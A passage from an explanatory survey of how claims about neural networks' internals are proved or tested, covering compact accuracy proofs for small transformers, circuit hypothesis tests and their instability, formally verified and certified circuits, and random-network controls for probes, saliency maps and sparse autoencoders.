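The program therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are fewer than 64³ = 262,144 such combinations, and the program assumes the worst order for each. This reduces the computation much more for longer sequences. Ten numbers can form over a billion billion sequences, but the program still checks combinations of only three. For four numbers, the cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3% and takes 2^25 operations, or about 34 million. This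 bound is below the true accuracy partly because the proof counts a sequence as wrong whenever one of its simpler versions fails, even if the network gets the original right.

A shorter proof has to use more knowledge of the mechanism to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. A number five below the largest gets only 1/483 as much attention. The program can therefore treat all numbers well below the largest as one group, and assume that copying any of them does as much harm as copying the worst. It then has to check only pairs of numbers. This *sub-cubic proof* guarantees an accuracy of at least 70.2% and takes 2^21 (about 2 million) operations.

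Half of that guarantee comes from a better way of adding worst cases. Suppose the right answer's lead is the sum of two parts. When the last number is high, the first part is 10 and the second is about −9. When the last number is low, they are −10 and about 11. The second part also varies by up to 0.5 in either direction for other reasons, so the lead is never below 0.5. If a program takes the worst case of each part separately, it gets −10 − 9.5 = −19.5, which would require the last number to be low and high at once. Moving the second part's average in each case into the first part fixes this. The first part is then always 1, the second is never below −0.5, and their sum gives the correct minimum of 0.5.

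| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2^47 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2^25 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, worst cases added separately | 34.9% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Simplified attention table | 67.5% | 2^22 | 2^12 |
| Simplified attention table, cruder error limit | 28.4% | 2^22 | 2^12 |
| Simplified direct path | 63.3% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
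| Simplified direct path, cruder error limit | 0.0003% | 2^21 | 2^13 |

The guarantees are averages over the 151 networks. The last four proofs replace a table with its largest component, which a program can find without multiplying out the whole table. This approximation works well for attention because the largest component is about 620 times the size of the next. The program must still bound the error from what the approximation leaves out. Only differences between the 64 answer scores matter, since raising all of them by the same amount doesn't change the model's answer. Bounding the error in those differences preserves most of the guarantee, while a cruder bound on the error's overall size can eliminate it. The 0.0003% in the last row is about 57 sequences out of 16,777,216.

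These simplifications saved no operations in such a small network. Gross and colleagues also could not make the part of the proof that deals with copying much shorter.

### How small errors compound

No account covers everything a network does. Researchers often test an account by *ablation*, which means replacing the activity of the parts it leaves out, for example with zeros, and checking whether the network still works. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of order on attention in this way, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. A proof has to be stricter, because its guarantee must hold whatever the unexplained parts do. The program therefore sets them to the values that lower accuracy the most, which Gross and colleagues call *pessimal ablation*.

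Repeatedly assuming the worst case makes a bound very loose. The attention table is the product of four matrices, and in each multiplication every entry is a sum of 32 terms. Suppose each term has a small error of the same size but unknown sign. If the signs are unrelated, the errors mostly cancel and their sum is typically about √32, or 5.7, times a single error, but if all the signs agree, it is 32 times. The worst case is then about 5.7 times the typical one after one multiplication and about 181 times after three.

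Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they approximated each of the four matrices separately. The resulting limit on the error in the attention table was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee trivial. Multiplying out the matrices would give a better limit, but a short proof is meant to avoid that work. In a network with many layers, the errors would compound again at every layer.

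### Does understanding lead to better proofs?

The researchers tried 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. To measure how much each strategy leaves unexplained, they counted the values needed to describe the network's behaviour if the strategy's assumptions about the network's structure are correct. Brute force needs 64 answer scores for each of 64⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof needs only the entries of a few small tables, about 12,800 in all.

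Shorter proofs tended to leave less unexplained, partly because the researchers built them around their account of the mechanism. Comparing different networks under the same proof strategy gives better evidence. Among the proofs that simplify the attention table, the guaranteed accuracy was higher for networks whose table was closer to a single component. For the strategy with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee. Since proof length was the same for every network, this suggests that a more accurate account gives a tighter bound. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights about the network.

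### Choosing between rival accounts

Compact proofs have been more revealing for networks that combine permutations. The network receives two reorderings of five objects and must return the single reordering that has the same effect as applying both in turn. Five objects can be reordered in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had given different accounts of how such networks do this, and *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a third. In this account, groups of neurons represent each reordering as a rearrangement of a fixed set of points, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions.

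If this account were exactly right, an answer's score would depend only on how it differs from the correct answer, so a single run of the network would be enough to check all 14,400 cases. Real networks fit the account only approximately, so the proof program builds an idealized network that fits it exactly and calculates the correct answer's lead over the other answers in that network. It then calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can be from the idealized ones. Whenever the lead exceeds that limit, the real network must be right.

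On 100 trained networks, the program took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, but guaranteed nothing for about half. The researchers found that many of the networks it failed on did not fit the account. Some had a quantity that varied between neurons when it should have been constant, and others lacked some of the required neurons. Among the 55 networks with neither fault, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

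The failed proofs thus exposed gaps in the researchers' understanding. Wu and colleagues also tried to build a proof from one of the earlier accounts, which says that each neuron responds identically to all the reorderings in certain families. For every network, the proof guaranteed only that accuracy was at least 0%. All the networks nevertheless have the property that the account describes. Wu and colleagues point out that turning an informal account into a proof involves choices, and that theirs may have been too pessimistic. A useless bound is therefore only weak evidence against an account, although a tight bound is strong evidence for one.

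### Networks with more kinds of layer

The network that finds the largest number contains only attention. Most transformers also have MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which are harder to summarize because their units, such as ReLUs, switch on and off. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied such a layer in a network that adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 59. Earlier work had shown that the network represents numbers as angles and that the MLP layer doubles these angles, but not how the layer does so.

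They found that the layer approximates an integral. For each frequency k that the network uses, the units together calculate roughly

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π and c is a possible answer. The result is largest when c is the correct sum. Each of the 512 units contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve of one of these integrals. The curve's slope is limited, so a program can bound the error from the positions and widths of the rectangles alone, without trying any inputs.

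In the main network Yip and colleagues studied, the proved limits on the error were 48% to 70% of the average size of the integral, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. The limits are loose because the proof assumes that all the rectangles err in the same direction, whereas their errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues count any limit below 100% as evidence that they have understood something about the layer. However, the limits apply only to the integral, not to the accuracy of the whole network. The pattern, in which every unit takes in and passes on the same main frequency, also appeared in only 100 of the 151 networks they trained.

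In all these studies, people had to write a new kind of proof for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this for language models. A *crosscoder* is a separately trained model that describes a network's activity in many layers at once as a sum of a few learned features. The proof starts from the crosscoder's description and limits the error layer by layer:

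error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from the layer,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 2 in each of ten layers, an error at the start would be multiplied by 1,024.

The researchers tried this on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. Their bounds for the whole model were vacuous, but they got meaningful ones within a single MLP layer. Much of the error arises because the proof uses only the largest feature at each unit, which on average made up 30% of the combined size of the features there. Training the crosscoder differently raised this share to 60%, and it still reconstructed the model's activity almost as well. The method may therefore improve, but according to the paper it cannot yet be applied directly to frontier models.

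### Estimates instead of worst cases

The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, does not expect proofs to scale to large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard because it must allow for every way parts of a network might interact, even by accident. Proving that there is no hidden pattern is often extremely difficult. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although it is widely expected to be true.

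The center proposes *heuristic explanations*, which treat quantities as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. For the matrix errors above, a heuristic explanation would use the typical factor of 5.7 instead of the worst-case 32. When the center applied this approach to the network that finds the largest number, the estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

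It also proposes *surprise accounting*, a way to measure the quality of such explanations. Its example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that returns TRUE in all 256 cases. With no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin tosses all landing heads, or 256 bits. A partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR gate, which returns TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. This takes 1 bit to state and reduces the total to about 107. A full explanation is that one half of the circuit always gives the opposite result to the other half, so the OR of the two must be TRUE. Describing the matching gates takes 23 bits, after which no surprise remains. The length of the explanation and the remaining surprise correspond to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, but here both are in bits and can be added.

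Heuristic explanations cannot guarantee anything, because an undiscovered connection can make an estimate badly wrong. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18 if the conditions are independent, but one in a million, a trillion times higher, if they always occur together. The center hopes that a thorough search for structure will make such mistakes unlikely, but that would be a much weaker assurance than a proof.

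The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a narrower goal the center adopted in 2025. The center conjectures that every network has a reasonably short explanation that an algorithm can use to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling can with the same computing time. The explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. If the conjecture is true, these explanations might help an engineer estimate the risk of failure, but they would not help anyone understand a network's decision.

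The center has made progress on networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, start with the distribution of the inputs and approximate the distribution at each layer in turn, tracking averages, covariances and departures from a normal distribution. They prove that this takes less computation than sampling, by a factor equal to the width, when networks of fixed depth are wide enough and the required error is small enough. The theorem covers polynomial units and limits the average error over randomly drawn networks, not the error for any particular one. In tests on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was sometimes over 100 times as efficient as sampling.

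The method did especially well on rare events. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, using about as much computing as N samples require. N samples would have only about a 1% chance of including such an event. But a random network has not learned anything, so it lacks the structure that makes trained networks hard to explain. The researchers compare their result to the base case of a proof by induction, and expect the step to trained networks to be much harder.

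### The distance to large language models

None of these studies gives a useful guarantee for a complete language model. The bounds were vacuous for the story-writing model, which is tiny by current standards but has about four thousand times as many parameters as the network that finds the largest number. Estimating the behaviour of trained networks from their internals is hard "even for tiny models", according to the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The center's *AlgZoo* offers networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters as challenging test cases for attempts to understand networks fully.

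Narrower guarantees may be easier to obtain. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies statements about a transformer's attention, such as which positions receive the most, for all inputs within a limited distance of a given input. Like the proofs of sufficient sets, these certificates do not cover the model's accuracy on other inputs.

A guarantee also needs a precise definition of a correct answer and of the inputs it covers. These are easy to specify when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or for the distribution of questions people will ask. Researchers can use a fixed dataset instead, but then the guarantee covers only that dataset, and they can find the exact score without a proof by running the model on all of it.

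## Testing and certifying claims about a network's parts

Accuracy proofs are infeasible for large language models, so researchers usually explain one behaviour of a model at a time. They treat the network as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and MLP layers, with an edge from each component to every later one that uses its output. A *circuit* is a part of this graph that connects the input to the output and is said to be responsible for the behaviour.

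Given the text "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", the language model GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) tends to continue with a number above 73. Researchers use ablation to argue that a particular circuit produces this behaviour. If they are right, the tendency should remain when they ablate everything except the circuit and disappear when they ablate only the circuit.

The result depends on what replaces the ablated activity. Zeros are simple, but some components may never output zero in normal use. Many researchers instead run the model on a similar text, such as one with 1901 in place of 1973, and copy the activity from that run. The copied values still indicate that a year comes next, but no longer that it must be later than 1973. A circuit found this way explains only how the model handles the difference between the two texts, and can leave out parts that do the same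 job for both.

### Hypothesis tests for published circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned these arguments into five tests and applied them to six circuits. Two came from networks that a compiler had built to run a known program, so the right circuit was known in advance. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models. Two of these are in GPT-2 Small, where one predicts later years and the other completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The induction circuit, from a two-layer network, repeats sequences from earlier in the text, for example by completing "Durs" as "Dursley". The docstring circuit, from a four-layer network, predicts variable names in the documentation of Python functions.

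| Test | Null hypothesis | Test statistic | Discovered circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40% to 60% of inputs | Share of inputs on which it does | None |
| Independence | Once the circuit is ablated, the remaining model's scores are unrelated to the full model's | A general measure of dependence, compared with its value after shuffling | Induction |
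| Minimality | Removing a given edge matters more than removing 90% of randomly added edges | Share of random edges that matter less | Induction, possibly docstring |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random one less than 90% of the time | Share of 100 random circuits that are less faithful | All four, up to some size of random circuit |
| Partial necessity | Ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random one at most 90% of the time | Share of 100 random circuits whose ablation does less damage | All four, against circuits from the rest of the model |

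In the tests for equivalence, independence and minimality, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes if the data do not contradict it. In the tests for sufficiency and partial necessity, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is unremarkable, and a circuit passes by beating at least 96 of the 100 random circuits.

All four discovered circuits failed the equivalence test because they outscored the full model on only 3% to 24% of inputs. The test is strict, since a circuit that scored slightly below the model on every input would fail. Even a perfect copy of the model would fail the test as written, because it would tie on every input. Shi and colleagues counted the compiled circuits as passing without running the test.

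The induction circuit's pass on the independence test is weak evidence, because a test on only 40 texts can easily miss a real dependence. The researchers did not measure how often their tests miss faults. Their results for the docstring circuit also conflict: the main results list it as minimal, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges mattered significantly more than random ones. Neither GPT-2 circuit was minimal. About half of the edges in the circuit for later years could be removed without any loss of faithfulness, as could about a fifth of the edges in the other circuit.

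The circuits did better when compared with random circuits. Both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Published circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, even if they fall short of the ideal.

When the replacement values came from an altered text, ablating all of GPT-2 Small did less damage than ablating either circuit alone. Replacing every value gives the model's normal output for the altered text, whereas replacing only some of them mixes signals from two texts. The damage from ablating a circuit is therefore, on its own, a poor measure of the circuit's quality.

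### How much circuits vary

These tests take a circuit as given. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) examines whether repeating the search would produce the same circuit. Circuit-finding software usually scores each edge on each prompt, combines the scores across prompts, and keeps the edges with the highest totals.

An edge's score is the change in the output when that edge carries its value from an altered prompt. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of the exact scores across prompts was often about half their mean. Exact scores take too many runs for large models, so most software estimates them from gradients. The standard deviation of these estimates often exceeded their mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard error to 10% of the mean. But many edges may have scores near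 the cutoff for inclusion in the circuit, and small errors can then change which ones are included.

Méloux and colleagues measured the effect with the *bootstrap*. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, so that some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all, and found a circuit for each dataset. They compared circuits by their *Jaccard overlap*, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.561 across three language tasks and three models, GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters each. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share 72% of their edges.

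The overlap was higher with newly generated prompts (0.790) and paraphrases (0.799). This is odd, because a fresh sample of the same size should cause about as much variation as a bootstrap sample. The difference may come from how the datasets were built, and the paraphrase average leaves out one task.

The choice of settings could matter even more. For the later-years task in a Llama model, two setups gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges, with only three edges in common. The setups differed in how they combined scores across prompts and in the values they used for ablation. Yet the circuits were about equally faithful, disagreeing with the full model on 19% and 20% of inputs. When the researchers added random noise to prompts, the circuits also depended on the amount of noise.

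Many of the circuits in this study were poor explanations. Those from the bootstrap disagreed with the full model on 44% of inputs on average, so highly faithful circuits might vary less. The study still shows that a single run is not enough. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples.

### Circuits verified over a region

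Ablation experiments compare a circuit with the network on a finite list of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a neural-network verifier to compare them on every input in a region. Their condition is

|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ for every z within ε of the chosen images,

with the ablated parts fixed at zero. Verifiers check one network at a time, so the researchers join the full network and a copy of the circuit into a single network with a shared input. The verifier then bounds the difference between the two outputs, since separate bounds would ignore how closely they move together.

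A second version of the condition lets the ablation values vary. The circuit runs on a fixed image x while the full network runs on an image z near x, and extra connections copy the activity of the ablated parts from the network into the circuit. The verifier checks that, for every such z, the circuit's output stays within δ of the network's output on x.

The researchers search for a circuit by applying the deletion algorithm to the network's components instead of its inputs. Hadad and colleagues compared verified circuits with circuits found by a search that checked only the chosen images, three at a time. The table gives results for the first condition, with changes of 0.001 to 0.015 per pixel.

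| Network | Components | Average circuit, images only | Share of these that hold over the region | Average verified circuit | Minutes per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 |

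(The paper gives 31 neurons for the digit network, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.) The verified circuits all hold over the region by construction, so it is more informative that most of the other circuits fail, although they are only slightly smaller.

For the three classifiers, the guarantee covers only the score of the correct class, which may differ from the network's by up to 2 points, or 5 for traffic signs, so the circuit could still choose another class. On the digits, the researchers also tried requiring the correct class to keep at least half of its lead over the runner-up. Verified circuits then averaged 12.0 neurons, compared with 5.2 for circuits checked only on the images. Allowing pixel changes of 0.05 under the original condition raised the verified average to 28.8 of the 34 neurons.

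When the ablation values could vary, 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zeros or average values met the condition, depending on the network. The verified circuits for CIFAR-10 kept an average of 66 of the 72 filters, so they do little to isolate a mechanism. The replacement values also came from images almost identical to x, so the ablated parts kept most of their information about x. If the network's output changes by less than δ across those images, even an empty circuit meets the condition.

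### Four grades of minimality

A small circuit is easier to understand, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network of six nodes and two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. Its output is the XOR of all six nodes, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1:

- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2
- v6 = 0

Equal pairs cancel, so the network returns x2. Ablation sets a node to 0. A circuit is faithful if it also returns x2 for all four possible inputs.

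A faithful circuit is *quasi-minimal* if removing at least one of its nodes breaks it. The full set of six nodes is quasi-minimal because removing v1 breaks it, even though removing v6 changes nothing. A circuit is *locally minimal* if removing any single node breaks it. The paper's example of a quasi-minimal circuit leaves out v6, but the remaining five nodes already meet this standard. The set {v1, v2, v3} is also locally minimal, but removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which is faithful by itself.

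A circuit is *subset-minimal* if removing any group of its nodes makes it unfaithful. The set {v2, v4} is subset-minimal because neither node alone returns x2. Only {v1} is *cardinally minimal*, meaning that no faithful circuit has fewer nodes.

Removing nodes one at a time can therefore stop far too early. Starting from all six nodes, the search removes v6 and then gets stuck at five, although one would be enough. As with probabilistically sufficient sets, this happens because adding a part can do harm. Here, adding v2 to the faithful circuit {v1} makes it unfaithful.

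Hadad and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if a circuit must work for a range of ablation values, under two conditions. The range must include the values that the components take on the inputs being explained, and it must allow any mixture of values from different inputs. Adding a component to a faithful circuit then only restricts that component to its real value, which the range already allowed, so the circuit stays faithful. One pass of removals is therefore enough to find a subset-minimal circuit.

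The requirement about mixtures is strong, and trained networks will probably seldom meet it exactly. For example, two neurons that copy the same input always have equal values, so no single input can set one to 0 and the other to 1.

If the conditions hold, the smallest circuit is the smallest set that includes at least one member of every group of components whose removal breaks the network. Sufficient sets and counterfactuals are related in the same way. Searching for such groups with up to three members gave a lower bound on circuit size for the digit network, and some of the circuits found by removing components one at a time were exactly that size.

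### Certifying a circuit against changes in the dataset

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the instability that Méloux and colleagues measured. Its method works with any circuit-finding algorithm. It deletes each example from the dataset with probability p, runs the algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit if the algorithm selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, such as 95%, after allowing for sampling error. The method rules a component out if the algorithm omits it that often, and otherwise abstains.

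The guarantee covers up to r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. If a run happens to delete all the edited examples, the edits cannot affect it. This occurs with probability p^r, so r edits can change a component's selection rate by at most 1 − p^r. A component selected in more than a share τ of runs therefore keeps a majority if

τ − (1 − p^r) ≥ 1/2.

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, one edit can lower the rate by at most 0.4, from 0.95 to 0.55. Two edits could lower it to 0.31, so the certificate covers only one edit.

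This argument does not fully prove the paper's theorem, which is that a component's certified status stays the same after the edits. It proves only that the majority result stays the same. Suppose the algorithm selects a component unless the dataset contains one particular photograph. Without that photograph, it selects the component in 100% of runs. With the photograph added, it selects the component only in the 60% of runs that delete the photograph. That is still a majority, but it is below 95%, so the component drops out of the certified circuit.

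For images, Anani and colleagues used 50 photographs per class and certified circuits against a single edit to that set. Bootstrap resampling leaves out about 18 of 50 photographs, so the certificate does not cover changes as large as those Méloux and colleagues studied. In ResNet-101, an image classifier with 3,840 channels to choose from, the certified circuits kept 34% of them and classified 95% of images correctly. Ordinary circuits kept 70% and classified 83% correctly, and the full network classified 78% correctly.

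These accuracies are hard to interpret because every test image belongs to the circuit's own class, so a circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. The certified circuits also scored 98% on ImageNet-O, a collection of images whose objects belong to none of the network's classes. This suggests that they tend to predict their own class whatever the image shows. On a vision transformer, another kind of network, certification changed the best accuracy by at most about 2 points.

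For GPT-2 Small, which has 32,491 candidate edges in this analysis, most of the certificates covered 42 to 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts. Covering that many edits required deleting each prompt with probability 0.99, which leaves one prompt per run on average and none at all in 37% of runs. If the algorithm selected nothing in the empty runs, no edge could be selected in more than 63% of runs, which is below the thresholds of 85% to 95%. The software must therefore handle empty runs in some other way, and redrawing the prompts whenever none remain would weaken the guarantee.

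Anani and colleagues also repeated the ResNet-101 procedure with 40 random seeds. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.973, so 1,000 runs are enough to make the voting reliable. This stability doesn't show that a circuit is faithful, because an algorithm that returned the same components for every dataset would also be perfectly stable.

### Labels for single neurons

Some explanations label a single neuron with a concept, such as "dog". *Network dissection*, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, labels neurons in image models by comparing where a neuron is active with where people have marked each concept. A simpler version records whether the neuron is active anywhere in an image and whether the image shows a dog. The match is the share of images on which these two records agree.

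For a label chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality again requires 738 random images for a 5-point margin. But labelling software picks the best of many concepts, so the analyst has to divide the risk of failure d among all K candidates, which gives

n = ln(2K/d) / (2e²).

For 1,000 concepts, this requires 2,120 images. Covering every label for all 2,048 neurons in a layer at once requires 3,645 images, regardless of the size of the rest of the network.

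A high match rate can still be uninformative. If 1% of images show a dog, a neuron that is never active matches "dog" on 99% of all images. A better measure divides the number of images with both a dog and an active neuron by the number with either. Only images with at least one of these count towards the sample. If they make up 2% of the collection, finding 738 of them requires examining about 37,000 images.

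The bound also does not show that the winning label is the best one, since "dog" and "wolf" may match almost equally well. The analyst can detect this with the bootstrap, by resampling the images many times, choosing a label each time, and counting how often each label wins. If "dog" wins 60% of the time and "wolf" 35%, reporting both is more honest. These percentages measure how stable the choice is, not the probability that a label is right. If the neuron responds to fur but "fur" is not on the list of labels, "dog" may win every time.

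A good match also doesn't show what causes a neuron to respond or whether the neuron affects the network's predictions. A neuron that responds to snow may match "husky" in a collection where most huskies stand in snow, and the bound will hold for new images from the same collection. A neuron whose output no later component uses can match "dog" perfectly without affecting any prediction. To find out whether a neuron matters, researchers have to ablate it and measure how the network's predictions change.

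## Random-network controls and explanations that are not unique

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time tested many small volumes of its brain separately, without correcting for the number of tests, and found places where the signal seemed to track the people's emotions. If 1,000 volumes contain only noise, about 50 will pass a test at the 5% level. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) retells the story as a warning.

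The paper repeats the exercise with a version of BERT with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and tested the main directions of variation in each layer's activity for correlation with the review's sentiment. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level. A simple classifier trained on the same activity also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove the correlations, as it would for the salmon, but not the classifier's success, which is real. A random network still turns different words into different patterns of activity, so a classifier can pick out the sentences that contain "dreadful" even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

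### How the control works

A *random-network control* measures how well an explanation method does when there is nothing learned to explain:

1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as the classifier's accuracy on new sentences.
2. Apply the method to the trained network and record the score.
3. Build B networks with the same architecture and random weights, and run the whole method on each, including any fitting.
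4. Count the random networks that score at least as high as the trained one, and calculate p = (1 + count) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The formula works for any number of random networks, B, because if training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 networks. But B limits how small p can get. The minimum is 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100.

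Some dead-salmon results can remain even after all the weights have been randomized, although the paper says none can. One random network in 20 will still pass at the 5% level, and an analyst who tests twelve layers separately has the same multiple-comparisons problem as the salmon study. A low p-value also shows only that the method responds to something training added, not that the explanation is right.

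What a random-network control tests depends on which parts of the network the analyst randomizes. The analyst can keep the trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that stand for words at the input, and randomize only the later layers. The control then tests whether training the later layers added anything beyond the embeddings.

### Saliency maps

Random-network controls are older than the salmon paper. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomized the weights of trained networks, either throughout the network or one layer at a time, and compared the saliency maps before and after. A gradient has to change in such a test. For f = w1·x1 + w2·x2, the gradient is (w1, w2), so new weights give a new explanation. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on their way back through the network. *Gradient based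 Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists it among the methods whose maps did not depend on the weights, which means those maps cannot show what a network has learned.

Whether a method passes the random-network test depends partly on the images, though. If a photograph shows one bird against an empty sky, almost any method will highlight the bird, whatever the weights are. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed, because the trained network's maps highlighted the relevant object and the random network's did not. A method that fails on one set of images may therefore still produce maps that depend on the weights in a different task.

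### Probes

The classifier in the BERT example is a *probe*, a simple model trained to predict some property from a network's activity. Researchers usually compare a probe's accuracy with random guessing. In three experiments, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* instead compares it with the accuracy of probes on 100 random networks.

For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did clearly better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The third experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, as it processed their names. The random versions of this model kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained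 about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training had added some geographic information to what was already in the embeddings.

BERT may have learned about sentiment despite its result on the sentiment task. Individual words predict a film review's sentiment so well that the layers can add little, at least as measured by a linear probe. The paper makes the same point about parts of speech and recommends reporting the trained network's advantage over the random ones. As with labels for single neurons, even a large advantage would not show that the network uses the information.

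### Sparse autoencoders

A probe looks for a property that the analyst has chosen in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* is meant to find the properties by itself. It rests on the hypothesis that a network represents many more concepts than it has neurons in a layer, by giving each concept a direction in the space of activity and using only a few at once. If x is the list of activities in a layer, the autoencoder approximates it as

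x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m·d_m,

where the d's are learned directions and nearly all the z's are zero. One part, the *encoder*, calculates the z's from x, and the other, the *decoder*, holds the directions. Training minimizes the squared error of the approximation while keeping the number or the total size of the non-zero z's small. For Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2,304 activities per layer, a typical autoencoder has 73,728 directions. Each direction with its z is called a *latent*, and researchers label it by looking at the texts in which its z is large.

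There are too many sets of texts (73,728) for people to read, so language models label the latents. One model writes a description of a latent from the texts that activate it most. Another uses the description to predict which other texts, or which words in them, activate the latent. The accuracy of these predictions is the *automated interpretability score*.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, calculated this score for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and for randomized versions of them. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped at every layer tested. The scores differed more in the smallest models. In another control, they replaced each word's embedding with fresh noise every time the word occurred, and the score fell to near chance.

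This control suggests why random networks do so well. As long as a word always enters the network in the same form, it produces a recognizable pattern, and "activates on the word *serendipitous*" accurately describes a latent. Random layers can preserve this structure because if x is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by any matrix W gives a sum of the same terms, with each direction d replaced by Wd.

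### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized the autoencoder instead. They froze either the decoder's directions or the encoder's weights at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. If the usual benchmarks measure whether an autoencoder has found real concepts, these restricted versions should score far worse than a fully trained one.

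The best frozen version scored close to the fully trained one: 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting a concept from a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The editing test changes latents to make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, but still say that Parisians speak French.

However, these figures come from different frozen versions, and no single version matched the trained autoencoder on every measure. The table gives results for one autoencoder design in the middle of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the model's activity that the autoencoder reproduces. Guessing would score 0.5 on probing.

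| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

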